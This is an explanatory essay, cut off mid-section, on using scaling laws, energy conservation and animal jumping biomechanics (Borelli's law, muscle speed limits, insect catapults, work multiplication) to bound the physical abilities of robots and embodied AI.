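# Using scaling and energy arguments to bound what embodied AI can do

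## What a scaling argument is, and what it can limit

A scaling argument uses the way quantities such as weight, strength and power change with size to work out what a body or machine can and cannot do. Biologists use such arguments to explain why heavy animals have thick legs, and engineers use them to judge whether a design that works as a model will work at full size. The result is usually a bound, which is a limit that a stated class of designs cannot pass, given stated assumptions and constants. A design that does not meet one of the assumptions may pass the limit without breaking any law of physics, as the first aeroplanes did with the astronomer Simon Newcomb's argument against flying machines.

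### Embodied AI, and limits that do not depend on cleverness

Embodied AI means an AI system that acts on the physical world through a body. In *Embodied AI in Action*, Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) give the examples of cars that drive themselves through traffic, robots that move goods around warehouses, and drones that inspect infrastructure. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe the field as the overlap of two older ones: industrial robots, which have bodies but little autonomy, and AI agents, which have autonomy but no body. They concede that the name is partly a marketing device. They also say that having a body should matter to policymakers because a system with one can hit or cut someone directly.

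A very capable embodied system may find plans that no forecaster would think of, so a list of plans that look unworkable proves little about what it can do. A physical limit on its body applies to every plan, because a drone with a better pilot still weighs the same and carries the same battery. The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* applies this argument to energy. However intelligent a system is, it must draw its energy from the sun, the Earth or the Moon, lose some of it to the thermodynamic limits on heat engines, and move the rest to where it needs it.

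The same essay predicts that such a system's inventions would look familiar to us. Its evidence is chess, where the program AlphaZero taught itself the game and mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. One reply objected that go gives a different impression. This prediction is the weaker half of the essay, since a law can rule out some machines without making the remaining ones familiar.

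In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list the fundamental limits on a superintelligence, which they define as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. The limits include the speed of light, the minimum energy needed for computing, and the time and energy needed to rearrange matter. They acknowledge that these limits do not easily show whether any particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, look for a ceiling of this general kind on AI development itself. But limits like the speed of light are too loose to settle whether a two-kilogram drone can carry a parcel fifty kilometres. Scaling arguments can settle questions like that one. They use weight, strength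 and stored energy, and they give sharper answers by assuming more.

### Dimensional analysis

Dimensional analysis is the easiest tool to use here. Every mechanical quantity has a dimension that combines mass, length and time. A speed, for example, is a length divided by a time, and an acceleration is a length divided by a time squared. Both sides of a correct equation must have the same dimension. *Beyond power limits* (Labonte and Holt, 2024) reminds biologists that an equation is wrong if its left side is a speed and its right side is not. This rule often determines most of a formula before anyone has done any mechanics.

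The top speed of a walk might depend on leg length *L*, body mass *m* and the acceleration of gravity *g*. The only combination of these with the dimension of a speed is √(*gL*). Mass drops out because neither *L* nor *g* contains any mass to cancel it. So the top walking speed must equal some plain number times √(*gL*), and a walker of the same build with legs four times as long should be able to walk twice as fast.

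Simple mechanics can supply the numerical constant that dimensional analysis leaves undetermined. A walker's body swings over the planted foot in an arc of radius *L*, and staying on that arc takes a force of *mv*²/*L* towards the foot. Gravity provides at most *mg*, so once *v*² exceeds *gL* the walker leaves the ground and is running. The ratio *v*²/*gL* is called the Froude number, after William Froude, who proposed it for comparing ships of very different sizes. The zoologist Alexander later used it to estimate the speeds of dinosaurs from their footprints. *Human Locomotion in Hypogravity* puts the theoretical maximum walking speed, where the Froude number is 1, at about 10 kilometres per hour for an average person.

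Adults start running before they reach this bound, at a Froude number near 0.5, according to *Vaulting mechanics successfully predict decrease in walk–run transition speed with incline*. For a leg of 0.9 metres, that is about 7.5 kilometres per hour. A bound shows what is impossible, but real performance may fall well short of it. This one also applies only to a walker whose leg stays stiff and keeps its length through the step, because the formula assumes this.

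### Galileo and the square-cube law

If a person 1.75 metres tall who weighs 70 kilograms doubled in height, breadth and depth, with the same flesh and bone, their volume would grow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times and they would weigh 560 kilograms. The cross-sections of their bones and muscles would grow only 2 × 2 = 4 times, so each square centimetre of thigh bone would carry twice the load. Muscle force is proportional to cross-section, so the giant would be four times as strong but eight times as heavy, or half as strong for its weight.

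Geometric similarity is the assumption that a larger version of a body keeps the same shape and materials. Under this assumption, a body *k* times as long has *k*² times the area and *k*³ times the weight. This relationship is called the square-cube law.

| Every length multiplied by | Bone and muscle cross-section | Weight | Load per unit of cross-section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 3 |
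| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

Biologists usually write the last column in terms of body mass. Stress, the load per unit of area, then grows as mass to the power of one third, as Dick and Clemente (2017) explain in *Where Have All the Giants Gone?*. They also report that in animals from 40 grams to 300 kilograms, the stress that would cause failure is two to ten times the peak stress in normal movement. If an animal's failure stress were four times its peak stress, normal movement would therefore bring it to the point of failure once it grew to four times its length, if only its size changed.

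The mismatch affects more than strength. What a body takes in or gives off through a surface grows with area, while its needs grow with volume. In *Organismal Design and Biomimetics*, Perricone, Santulli and colleagues (2021) explain that a larger body runs short of oxygen and food for its cells unless it adds surface, as the folds of the human intestine do. They use this to warn designers, who often copy a structure from nature and find that it stops working at another size.

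The law goes back to Galileo's dialogue *Two New Sciences* (1638). Michael Fowler's *Galileo on Scaling* reprints the opening, in which three men discuss an old Venetian shipyard workman's remark that a big vessel needs heavier bracing at its launch than a small one, or it may break apart under its own weight. Sagredo finds this absurd, because a large triangle has the same geometric properties as a small one. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, answers that ships are made of matter, and that every machine and structure has a "necessary limit beyond which neither art nor nature can pass", provided the material and proportions stay the same.

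The proof uses a beam that sticks out of a wall. Enlarging the beam *k* times multiplies its weight by *k*³ and makes that weight act *k* times further from the wall, so the turning effort that tends to snap the beam grows as *k*⁴. Resistance to bending grows only as the cube of the thickness, *k*³. Among beams of one shape and one material, exactly one size can therefore just hold itself up. Larger beams break under their own weight, and smaller ones can carry extra load. Galileo thought that a small dog could probably carry two or three dogs its own size and doubted that a horse could carry even one horse.

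To show what scaling means for giants, Galileo drew a bone at three times its natural length, grotesquely thickened so that it could do the same work for the larger animal. By his rule for beams that only just support themselves, thickness must grow as the square of length, so a beam three times as long has to be nine times as thick. According to *Galileo Among the Giants* (2023), he chose this example deliberately, since members of his scientific society, the Academy of the Lynx, were discussing giant fossil bones.

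Galileo argued that a giant would need either a harder material or a monstrous shape. Simplicio, the third speaker in the dialogue, then brings up the whale, which is said to be ten times as large as an elephant and yet does not collapse. Salviati concedes that he had missed another possibility, which is to reduce the load on the body, as water does by supporting the whale's weight. The limit on land animals survived, but Galileo had to add a condition to account for an animal that already existed.

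### Force, energy and power

Galileo's limit concerns force. Most questions about robots also involve energy and power, which people confuse in everyday speech. A force is a push or a pull, measured in newtons; a one-kilogram bag of sugar presses on a table with about 10 newtons. Work is force multiplied by the distance through which it moves something, measured in joules, so lifting the bag one metre takes about 10 joules. Energy is the capacity to do work and is also measured in joules. Power is the rate of doing work, measured in watts, or joules per second. A 70-kilogram person who climbs a three-metre flight of stairs does about 2,060 joules of work against gravity. Climbing it in ten seconds takes 206 watts, while running up in three seconds takes nearly 690 watts.

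Dividing by mass makes machines of different sizes comparable. Specific energy is energy per kilogram. A good lithium-ion cell stores around 0.9 million joules per kilogram and petrol about 45 million, although an engine wastes most of petrol's energy as heat. Specific power is power per kilogram. The unhurried stair-climber delivers about 3 watts per kilogram of body mass, and a 1,500-kilogram car with a 100-kilowatt engine delivers about 67. High specific energy does not guarantee high specific power. Chocolate holds more than twenty times as much energy per kilogram as a lithium-ion cell, but it could not power a drone. For a machine that carries its own energy store, specific energy governs how far it can travel, while specific power determines whether it can leave the ground.

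Dimensional analysis helps to distinguish energy from power. Energy has the dimensions of mass times length squared over time squared, and power has the dimensions of energy divided by time. In a dispute over what limits a jumping animal, Labonte and Holt conclude from this that the energy a muscle delivers can't be calculated from only its power and the mass it moves. The calculation also needs a time, a distance or a force. The same mistake can occur in forecasts about robots. A motor rated at 500 watts may throw a ball hard or feebly, depending on how long it can push.

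### What a bound rests on

If a perfect motor turned all of a battery's 0.9 million joules per kilogram into height, the battery could lift itself about 92 kilometres, since raising one kilogram by one metre takes 9.8 joules. This estimate rests on three premises of quite different strength.

The first is conservation of energy. A machine needs energy to gain height, and that energy has to come from somewhere. No design or degree of intelligence can change this, and the law is among the best-tested in physics.

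The figure of 0.9 million joules is a material constant, a measured property of a particular material. Such constants can stay nearly the same across a wide range of body sizes. Dick and Clemente report that bone fails at about the same stress in animals from 40 grams to nearly 700 kilograms, and that the maximum force of muscle fibres did not differ across a 25,000-fold range of body size. But biologists use a looser standard of constancy than physicists do. Labonte and Holt describe the work and power that a given amount of muscle can deliver as highly conserved because they vary by no more than a factor of ten. A material constant also limits only machines that use the material. A better battery chemistry would raise the 92-kilometre figure, and a robot with electric motors is not subject to the limits of muscle.

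Finally, the argument makes an assumption about design, in this case that the battery takes in no energy on the way up. A solar panel or a power cable from the ground would make this assumption false without violating the conservation law. Geometric similarity is also a design assumption, and living animals often don't fit it. *The evolutionary biomechanics of locomotor function in giant land animals* reports that the force muscle exerts per unit of area, a material constant, is the same across species, but that the limb muscles of most mammals, birds and lizards thicken faster with size than geometric similarity predicts.

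Posture matters even more. Small mammals crouch and large ones stand straight, which improves the leverage of their muscles by nearly enough to cancel the expected rise in stress. Dick and Clemente estimate that this works up to about 300 kilograms, when the legs are already almost as straight as they can go. Beyond that, the remaining way to limit stress is to move more slowly. Even so, dinosaurs reached 50,000 kilograms. *Built for bulk*, a study of the long-necked sauropods, used computer models in which bone stress rose with body mass to the power of 0.80 in a narrow-stanced group and only 0.23 in a wide-stanced one. The exact exponents call for some caution because the models cover a limited set of fossils, but the gap between them is wide.

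Design assumptions are the weakest of the premises. A builder can deliberately violate a design assumption, but not the conservation of energy. The person who derived the bound may also not have noticed making the assumption.

### The order of work

The first step in bounding a claim about a robot is to state it in numbers. "Small drones could carry heavy loads" is too vague to bound, but it can be replaced with "a two-kilogram drone carries one kilogram for fifty kilometres", which can be checked against a physical limit. The next step is to derive that limit, from a conservation law where possible, using only the constants and assumptions needed to get a number.

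The next step, which usually takes longest, is to look for ways around the limit. The machine might store energy slowly and release it fast, or add up many strokes of a motor. The argument might also have assumed a fixed shape that a builder could change. Numbers borrowed from animals need to be checked against the original measurements, and the energy account needs to be checked for missing sources or savings. If an animal or machine already does the thing, that settles the question at any stage, because no sound bound can rule it out.

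Any limit that remains applies to the robot's body. Limits of control, meaning what current software can make that body do, are best treated separately, because better software can remove them without changing the body. The bound also needs an estimate of the chance that the argument behind it contains a mistake. It can then be used in forecasts, such as those about factories where robots build more robots or machines that kill on a vast scale.

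## Stating the claim as a number and deriving the bound: how high can an animal jump?

We can't check the claim "it could leap a wall" without numbers. Suppose the jumper weighs 30 kilograms and starts from a standstill. *Effects of Isometric Scaling on Vertical Jumping Performance* (Bobbert, 2013) defines jump height as the rise of the centre of mass after the feet leave the ground. Bobbert points out that if height were measured from the bottom of the crouch, standing up would count as a jump. An animal can clear a wall even if its centre of mass rises by less than the wall's height, because its centre of mass starts above the ground and it can tuck in its legs. We will take the claim to be that the centre of mass rises by 2 metres.

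Lifting 30 kilograms by 2 metres takes 30 × 9.8 × 2 = 588 joules. To rise that far, the jumper must leave the ground at √(2*gh*), or 6.3 metres per second. If its legs push over 0.4 metres with steady acceleration, its average speed during the push is half the take-off speed, so the push lasts 0.13 seconds and the average power is about 4,600 watts. With the claim stated as a mass, a height and a time, we can compare the energy, speed and power it requires with what muscles or motors deliver.

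### Borelli's law

The oldest bound on jumping goes back to Giovanni Borelli's book on animal movement, *De Motu Animalium* (1680). It is based on the work limit, the most energy a muscle can deliver in one stroke.

A muscle pulls with a force equal to its stress σ (force per unit of area) times its cross-section *A*. As it contracts, it shortens by some fraction ε of its length *l*, and biologists call this fraction the strain. Work is force times distance, so the most work the muscle can do is

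*W* = σ*A* × ε*l* = σε*V*

where *V* is the muscle's volume. If all of this work goes into height, then *W* = *mgh*, and

*h* = (*V*/*m*) × σε/*g*

The result does not depend on body size. By the square-cube law, a body twice as long is half as strong for its weight, but its muscles pull over twice the distance, so they do the same work per kilogram. Animals with the same build and kind of muscle should therefore all jump to the same height, whether they weigh a gram or a tonne.

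*Dynamic similarity and the peculiar allometry of maximum running speed* (Labonte, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) collects typical values for the constants. Muscle exerts a stress of about 250,000 newtons per square metre, shortens by about 0.3 of its length and has a density of 1,060 kilograms per cubic metre, which gives 71 joules per kilogram of muscle. Limb muscle makes up about a fifth of the body in many animals, so this amounts to 14 joules per kilogram of body mass, enough for a jump of 1.4 metres.

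*Why do Large Animals Never Actuate Their Jumps with Latch-Mediated Springs?* (Sutton, Mendoza and colleagues, 2019) uses 15 joules per kilogram, which gives a jump height of 15/9.8, or about 1.5 metres. The paper describes this figure as the energy density of muscle, but its calculation gives 15 joules to every kilogram of the mass being moved. Applying the figure to the muscle alone, with a muscle share of 10 to 20 per cent, would give a jump of 15 to 30 centimetres, which is less than a healthy cat can jump.

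Sutton and colleagues compared the prediction with published jumps by 140 species whose jumping muscles make up 10 to 20 per cent of the body. The highest jumps by large animals were 1.54 metres, by a domestic dog, and 1.40 metres, by a rock wallaby. The agreement with the prediction is partly luck, because the dog also raised its body by about 0.3 metres while its legs were still straightening, so its muscles did enough work for 1.8 metres, or nearly 18 joules per kilogram. The bush baby, a primate of about 300 grams, jumps as high as 2 metres.

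A 2-metre jump needs 19.6 joules per kilogram of body mass, which is above the limit of 15. But bush babies already jump that high, so the limit must be too low for some bodies. The limit's weak point is its constants, such as the share of body mass that is leg muscle. Bobbert reports that this share is about 25 per cent in a bush baby and only about 17 per cent in a human. At 71 joules per kilogram of muscle, 25 per cent gives 1.8 metres. Sutton and colleagues attribute the bush baby's spectacular jumps to mechanisms that their model leaves out, such as a dip before the jump and leverage that changes during the push. Borelli's formula correctly accounts for the energy of a single muscle stroke, but 1.5 metres is an estimate for a typical body, and a determined breeder or engineer could beat it.

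### The objection from time

Borelli's law puts no limit on how fast a muscle can do its work. The zoologist H. C. Bennet-Clark saw that this omission matters most for small animals, and that the flea was the clearest case. Bennet-Clark and Lucey (1967), in *The Jump of the Flea*, filmed rabbit fleas weighing 0.45 milligrams at 1,000 frames per second. The legs straightened in less than one frame, so they had to estimate the acceleration from the length of the blur. The flea reached about 1 metre per second in 0.75 to 1 millisecond, accelerating at more than 100 times the acceleration of gravity.

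A flea's jump takes only half a joule per kilogram, which Borelli's law easily allows, but the flea has very little time to deliver it. Bennet-Clark and Lucey assumed that a fifth of the flea was working muscle, as powerful as a bumblebee's flight muscle. Even so, the muscle would need more than 40 milliseconds to supply the energy. A muscle also takes perhaps 3 milliseconds to start pulling, and by then the flea is in the air. They concluded that the flea stores energy before it jumps. The next section covers such insect catapults.

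Bennet-Clark later turned this into a general limit. A jumper that pushes steadily over a distance *s* and leaves the ground at speed *v* pushes for a time 2*s*/*v*, so its average power per kilogram is *v*³/(4*s*). A jumper a tenth as long has a tenth of the time to reach the same speed, so its muscles must supply ten times the power per kilogram. If muscle can supply only a fixed amount of power per kilogram, then *v* grows as the cube root of *s*. Under geometric similarity *s* grows as the cube root of mass, so take-off speed grows as mass to the power of 1/9. A jumper with a thousandth of the mass would therefore reach about a fifth of the height.

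Sutton, Doroshenko and colleagues tested this on growing mantises in *Take-off speed in jumping mantises depends on body size* (2016). Mantises jump by direct muscle contraction, without a catapult, and keep nearly the same proportions from a 5-milligram hatchling to a 1,200-milligram adult. Take-off speed should not change with mass if energy is the limit. It should scale with mass to the power 1/9 (0.11) if power is the limit, and 1/6 (0.17) if acceleration is. In 50 animals the measured exponent was 0.12, and power per kilogram of muscle showed no significant trend with size. The researchers concluded that power was the limit.

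### The force–velocity curve

The physiology behind the objection is that muscle pulls less hard the faster it shortens. The physiologist A. V. Hill measured this in 1938, and biologists call the relationship the force–velocity curve. Sutton and colleagues' 2019 model uses a standard version of it. If *r* is the shortening speed as a fraction of the muscle's top speed, the force falls to

(1 − *r*)/(1 + 4*r*)

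of its maximum. At a tenth of top speed the muscle still exerts 64 per cent of its full force. At half of top speed it exerts 17 per cent, and at top speed nothing. Power is force times speed, so it is zero at both ends of the curve and peaks at about 31 per cent of top speed. With the stress given above and a top speed of ten muscle lengths per second, the peak is about 225 watts per kilogram of muscle. Measured maxima range from 100 to 500, according to the mantis study, and *An Exemplar of Energy Accounting* puts the limit at roughly 100.

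A small body has short muscles, which must shorten by more of their own lengths per second to reach a given take-off speed. Muscles pull more weakly when they shorten faster, so they do less work. In the 2019 model, a 1-kilogram body received 11.25 of the 15 joules per kilogram, enough to jump 1.1 metres, and a 1-gram body received only 3.6, enough to jump 37 centimetres.

Bobbert measured the effect by shrinking a computer model of a human. The full-sized model weighed 82 kilograms and jumped 40 centimetres. At a tenth of the length and a thousandth of the mass, with the same shape and type of muscle, it jumped 6 centimetres. Letting the muscles switch on almost instantly added only 2.5 centimetres, so most of the loss came from the force–velocity curve. Real mouse lemurs of about that size jump 33 centimetres, more than five times as high. They have faster muscle and different proportions,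 so the shrunken human model is a poor guide to how high small animals can jump.

One result of Bobbert's simulation counts against Bennet-Clark's version of the limit. The model's muscles had the same maximum power per kilogram at every size, yet the peak power that reached the body fell from 49 to about 25 watts per kilogram as the model shrank. The small model jumped badly while using a smaller share of its muscles' maximum power.

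### Why power alone does not fix the height

Labonte and Holt argue that the idea of a power limit is itself the problem. They start from the dimensional point in the previous section, that calculating an energy from a power and a mass also requires a distance, a time or a force. Biologists who used the power limit chose different ones. Bennet-Clark fixed the distance of the push, while others fixed its duration or the force of the muscle.

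These choices give very different answers. Every row of the table assumes that power grows in proportion to body mass. The last column shows how high an animal would jump if it had a thousandth of the mass of one that jumps 1 metre.

| Quantity added to power | How it grows with body mass *m* | Take-off speed grows as | Jump at a thousandth of the mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of the push | *m*^(1/6) | *m*^(1/12) | 32 cm |
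| Distance of the push | *m*^(1/3) | *m*^(1/9) | 22 cm |
| Force of the muscle | *m*^(2/3) | *m*^(1/3) | 1 cm |

All three rows are supposed to describe what happens when power is the limit, and all use the same power. The thirtyfold spread comes entirely from the added quantity. Labonte and Holt conclude that changing a muscle's power is neither necessary nor sufficient to change the energy it delivers, so power can't set the limit.

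The added quantity also brings in assumptions that are easy to miss. Five quantities describe a steady push: force, mass, speed, time and distance. Newton's laws link them by two equations, so choosing any three determines the other two. Fixing the mass, power and distance therefore also fixes the force. In Bennet-Clark's version, the force has to grow as mass to the power of 8/9. But muscle force grows with cross-section, which under geometric similarity grows as mass to the power of 2/3. The argument assumes that large and small animals have the same shape, but it needs the large ones to be stronger than that shape allows.

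In Borelli's law, the work a muscle does determines the height of the jump, whatever combination of force and distance produces that work. A muscle that does 100 joules of work gives the body 100 joules whether it pulls hard over a short distance or gently over a long one.

### A limit on speed

Labonte and Holt still agree with Bennet-Clark that small animals that jump by direct muscle contraction fall short of Borelli's law, but they attribute the shortfall to the muscle's top shortening speed. Once the muscle reaches that speed, it can't push the body any faster, even if it has most of its stroke left.

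The top speed translates directly into an energy. Muscles act on the body through joints, which work as levers. Polet and Labonte (2024), in *Optimal Gearing of Musculoskeletal Systems*, write *G* for the ratio of the force a limb puts out to the force its muscle puts in. A limb with *G* = 0.3 delivers 30 per cent of the muscle's force and moves 1/0.3 times as fast. If the muscle's top speed is *v*max, the body can't exceed *v*max/*G*, and the most kinetic energy the muscle can give it in one contraction is

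*K* = ½*m*(*v*max/*G*)²

Labonte and Holt call this the kinetic energy capacity. The muscle can deliver no more than *K* and no more than its work limit *W*, so the smaller of the two is the bound. Their ratio, Γ = *K*/*W*, is the physiological similarity index. The muscle reaches its maximum speed before the end of its stroke if Γ is below 1, and the end of its stroke first if Γ is above 1. Labonte had introduced this ratio earlier, in *A theory of physiological similarity in muscle-driven motion*, as the "effective inertia".

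The index Γ grows as mass to the power of 2/3. Muscle length, and with it *v*max, grows as the cube root of mass, so *K* grows as mass to the power of 5/3, while *W* grows only in proportion to mass. For running animals, Labonte and colleagues take a muscle length of 3 centimetres in a 1-kilogram body, a top speed of ten lengths per second and *G* = 0.3. The speed limit is then 0.03 × 10/0.3 = 1 metre per second. They assume that half the limb muscle, a tenth of body mass, works in each step, which gives a work limit of √(2 × 71 × 0.1), or 3.8 metres per second. Γ is the square of the ratio of these two speeds, about 0.07 for a 1-kilogram runner, and it reaches 1 at about 54 kilograms. By this estimate, the speed limit is the lower of the two for nearly every land animal.

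The idea explains some observations that a power limit does not. Rhinoceros beetles can carry up to 30 times their own mass without slowing down, which is puzzling if their muscles are already producing maximum power. If the muscles have instead reached their top speed with most of their capacity for work unused, they can use that spare capacity to carry a heavier load. The index also helps explain why the fastest runners are of middling size. Small animals are limited by muscle speed and larger ones by muscle work, and in the largest animals gravity takes a growing share of that work. Labonte and colleagues fitted this account to more than 600 running speeds with one free parameter. The fitted value was 8.1, because runners build up speed over many steps, and a separate estimate from how animals accelerate gave 8.7.

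The mass at which the changeover happens is much less certain than its existence. Other statistical studies of running find that speed stops rising at 31 and 119 kilograms, on either side of the 54. Jump heights level off at around 10 kilograms in Sutton and colleagues' 140 species. In their model, a 1-kilogram jumper can use 75 per cent of its muscles' work, while with the running constants it could use 7 per cent. The running constants would also limit a 30-kilogram dog to a take-off speed of 3.1 metres per second and a jump of half a metre, a third of the height a real dog reaches. The exponent is safer to borrow than the constants, because muscle length and leverage differ between limbs and between tasks, and the kinetic energy capacity grows as the square of muscle length and falls as the square of *G*.

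The mantises don't fit a pure speed limit, which gives an exponent of 1/3, nearly three times the measured 0.12. Near Γ = 1, the force–velocity curve makes the changeover gradual and the exponent falls between 1/3 and 0, so the mantises could fit if their legs work in that range. The 2016 study recorded the body's motion, but settling the question would also require the muscles' shortening speeds. Labonte and Holt don't call the older work wrong, since every version of the power limit contains a hidden limit on speed. *Muscle power amplification may enhance sprint performance and broaden the thermal performance*, a study of sprinting lizards, mentions both explanations and notes that elastic tissue would help the muscle do more work under either.

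A designer can also change the speed limit by changing the leverage, *G*. Polet and Labonte show that leverage does not change the work limit, because a lever that halves the force doubles the distance. But halving *G* makes the kinetic energy capacity four times as large. When outside forces are negligible, the best leverage makes Γ equal to 1, so the muscle reaches its top speed just as it finishes its stroke. For the strike of a praying mantis's foreleg, this gives *G* = 0.018, and the measured values run from 0.017 to 0.058. In a jump, an animal with very low leverage must crouch deeper and use more of its work to lift itself before take-off.

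### Checking that the limiting quantity is enough

Anyone deriving a bound should name the limiting quantity and check that it determines the answer by itself. The work done per kilogram determines the height of a jump, because dividing it by *g* gives the height. Take-off speed *v* also determines it, since the height is *v*²/(2*g*), but power alone does not.

Suppose a company advertises a 30-kilogram legged robot with 5,000 watts of motor power, more than the 4,600 watts that the 2-metre claim seemed to need. If the feet stay on the ground for 0.13 seconds, the motors can deliver 650 joules, which is enough. If the legs are short and the push lasts 0.05 seconds, the same motors can deliver only 250 joules and the robot rises at most 0.85 metres. The 4,600-watt figure assumed a push over 0.4 metres, and the advertisement gives no leg length.

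The muscle figures do not apply to this robot either. A motor has a top speed, so a limit like the kinetic energy capacity still applies when it drives the legs directly. But a muscle's stroke ends when it has shortened by about a third, while a motor can keep turning. If the robot can store the energy from those extra turns, the work of a single stroke no longer limits how high it can jump.

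## Looking for stored energy and repeated strokes: catapults and jumping machines

A flea's muscles are far too slow to power its jump while it pushes off, so they slowly load a spring beforehand. A latch holds the spring, and releasing the latch delivers the energy fast. Biologists call this latch-mediated spring actuation, and it works like a catapult. An electric motor can go further by winding a spring with thousands of turns before letting it go. A bound on how high, fast or hard a machine can move therefore needs a check for both stored energy and repeated strokes.

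### How a flea and a locust load a spring

*How Fleas Jump* describes the mechanism that Bennet-Clark and Lucey proposed, which they worked out partly by building a model 400 times the size of the insect. A hook of cuticle, the hard material of an insect's skeleton, catches on a ridge of the thorax. The main muscle that pushes the hind leg down then contracts, but its tendon pulls on the wrong side of the joint's pivot, so the leg stays folded and the muscle's work squeezes a pad of resilin, a rubbery protein. A small part of the muscle at the base of the leg then tugs the tendon sideways across the pivot. The force of the compressed resilin now turns the leg downwards, and the flea takes off.

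Biologists continued to disagree about which part of the flea's leg pushes against the ground. Some thought the spring presses the trochanter, a segment near the top of the leg, onto the ground. Others thought the lower segments act as levers that press the foot down. *Biomechanics of jumping in the flea* (2011) compared simulations of both mechanisms with high-speed images of real jumps. The comparison supported the lever mechanism, according to Wall Lab's *The Biomechanics of the Jumping Flea* (2011), which gives take-off speeds of up to 1.9 metres per second for fleas of 0.7 milligrams. At that speed, a flea has about 1.8 joules of kinetic energy per kilogram of body mass, enough to rise 18 centimetres without air resistance.

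Insect springs differ in composition. Relative to body mass, a froghopper has ten times as much resilin as a flea, according to *Resilin and chitinous cuticle form a composite structure for energy storage*. But resilin seems to hold only a small part of the froghopper's stored energy, with stiff cuticle holding the rest.

The desert locust uses two opposing muscles in its hind leg to jump (Taylor, Deeming and Sutton, 2024, *Kinematics and energetics of the desert locust*). The flexor, which bends the knee, contracts first and locks the leg. The extensor, which straightens the knee, then pulls against the lock, stretching its own tendon and bending a thickened band of cuticle. When the flexor relaxes, the lock opens and both springs recoil. A typical adult male puts 9 to 11 millijoules into a jump, and the push lasts 25 to 30 milliseconds. Peak power is between 450 and 2,000 watts per kilogram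 of muscle, compared with about 100 for muscle acting directly.

Other insects have catapults that deliver far more power. In their 2016 study of mantises, Sutton and colleagues mention catapults that reach 160,000 watts per kilogram of muscle, at least 300 times the highest figure for muscle alone. The muscles stay within their own power limit because they contract slowly, at close to full force, and load a spring that supplies the power.

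### Motor, spring and latch each have a limit

Archery has the same three parts. The archer's arm is the motor, the bow is the spring and the fingers are the latch. The arm can pull slowly and hard, and the bow then throws the arrow without also having to move the arm. But a bow is unsuitable for launching a heavy stone. *The principles of cascading power limits* (Ilton, Bhamla and colleagues, 2018) begins with this example, then develops a mathematical model of when a spring helps and what limits it.

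The motor in their model pulls with at most 20 newtons, moves at no more than 5 metres per second and has a range of 5 millimetres. If the motor pushes a projectile directly, the projectile can't leave faster than 5 metres per second, however light it is. If the motor loads a well-matched spring first, the spring holds half of 20 newtons times 5 millimetres, or 0.05 joules. With that energy, an ideal spring would throw a 0.1-gram projectile at about 32 metres per second. A 100-gram projectile can go faster without the spring. The spring's 0.05 joules give it 1 metre per second, while the motor alone can do up to 0.1 joules of work on it, for nearly 1.4 metres per second.

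Real springs do worse than ideal ones because they have to accelerate their own mass. A spring made of soft material must be thick and heavy to resist the motor's full force, while one made of stiff material can be thin and light, but the force may break it. Ilton and colleagues suggest that this tradeoff is why frogs store energy in long collagen tendons while much smaller froghoppers use stiffer cuticle.

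The latch matters because it takes time to move out of the way. In the simulations, a slow-moving latch with a rounded edge reduced the projectile's energy, and the smallest projectiles lost the most. A slow enough release can eliminate the gain in power.

The three parts also have to match. When Ilton and colleagues raised the motor's force above 20 newtons but kept the same spring and range of motion, the projectile's energy did not increase. Likewise, a stronger motor would not raise the energy of a robot's launch unless the designer also changed the spring or how far the motor compresses it.

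### A spring still depends on one stroke of the muscle

In an animal, one contraction supplies all the energy in the spring, so Borelli's law still limits the height of the jump. Young desert locusts weighing from 5 to 1,000 milligrams take off at similar speeds, as the law predicts, whereas the mantises in the previous section jumped faster as they got heavier. Leg length doesn't affect a catapult's take-off speed either, because longer legs release the same spring energy over more time.

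The spring also can't store all the work that the muscle could do. A muscle pulls hardest near the start of its stroke and weakens as it shortens, while a spring offers no resistance at first and more as it stretches. Early in the stroke, the spring resists too little for the muscle to use its full strength, and late in the stroke the muscle is too weak to stretch the spring any further.

A simplified muscle gives an estimate of this loss. Suppose its force falls steadily from *F* to zero over a stroke of length *d*, so the most work it can do is ½*Fd*. The best spring stops the muscle halfway, where the force is *F*/2 and the stretch is *d*/2. It then stores ½ × *F*/2 × *d*/2, or *Fd*/8, which is a quarter of the available work. For the 2019 model, Sutton and colleagues used the measured curve of a cat's calf muscle and the best possible spring, and found that the spring stored 28 per cent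 of the available work. The fraction is the same at every body size.

In the model, animals lighter than 2.5 grams jump higher with a catapult, and heavier ones jump higher without it. The muscle could supply 15 joules per kilogram, but the spring delivers 4.2, enough for a jump of 43 centimetres. A muscle that drives the leg directly also loses energy, because it produces less force the faster it shortens, but that loss shrinks as the animal grows. The two losses are equal at a body mass of 2.5 grams.

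In Sutton and colleagues' data on 140 species, the best catapult jumper reached 0.49 metres, while the dog reached 1.54 metres. Catapult jumpers showed no trend with size. Frogs, which weigh from about a gram to almost a kilogram, combine both mechanisms, and their results were scattered. Sutton and colleagues knew of no animal above a kilogram that jumps mainly with a latched spring. They could not test the pattern with statistics that allow for shared ancestry, because the family tree of insects is too uncertain. The 2.5-gram crossover is also approximate, because real muscles take time to reach full force, which would move it to somewhat larger animals.

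The 0.49-metre figure looks low. The 2016 mantis study reports take-off speeds of up to 5 metres per second for the best jumping insects. At that speed an insect has 12.5 joules of kinetic energy per kilogram, three times the model's limit for a catapult and enough to lift it nearly 1.3 metres in a vacuum. Air resistance can't explain the gap, because Sutton and colleagues calculated their heights from take-off speeds. They left out species with unusually small or large jumping muscles, which may explain some of it. Another possible reason is that a muscle that only loads a spring doesn't need to contract quickly. Ilton and colleagues note that trap-jaw ants and mantis shrimps load their springs with slow, forceful muscles, and a more forceful muscle does more work in each stroke. The argument that a spring stores only part of the muscle's work is sound, but it is unsafe to apply the figure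 of 15 joules per kilogram to every insect.

### Adding up strokes

A motor can wind a spring over many turns. If it moves in short steps, a ratchet can hold each step while the motor takes the next. Adding up the energy of many strokes or turns before releasing it is called work multiplication. Hawkes, Xiao and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Engineered jumpers overcome biological limits via work multiplication*. They point out that nobody has found ratchets or rotary motors in living things above the scale of the cell. The proteins inside a muscle ratchet along one another, but the muscle as a whole shortens only once per jump.

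The analysis covers machines that jump by pushing against the ground without losing mass, which excludes rockets and arrows. It compares three limits on the energy of a jump.

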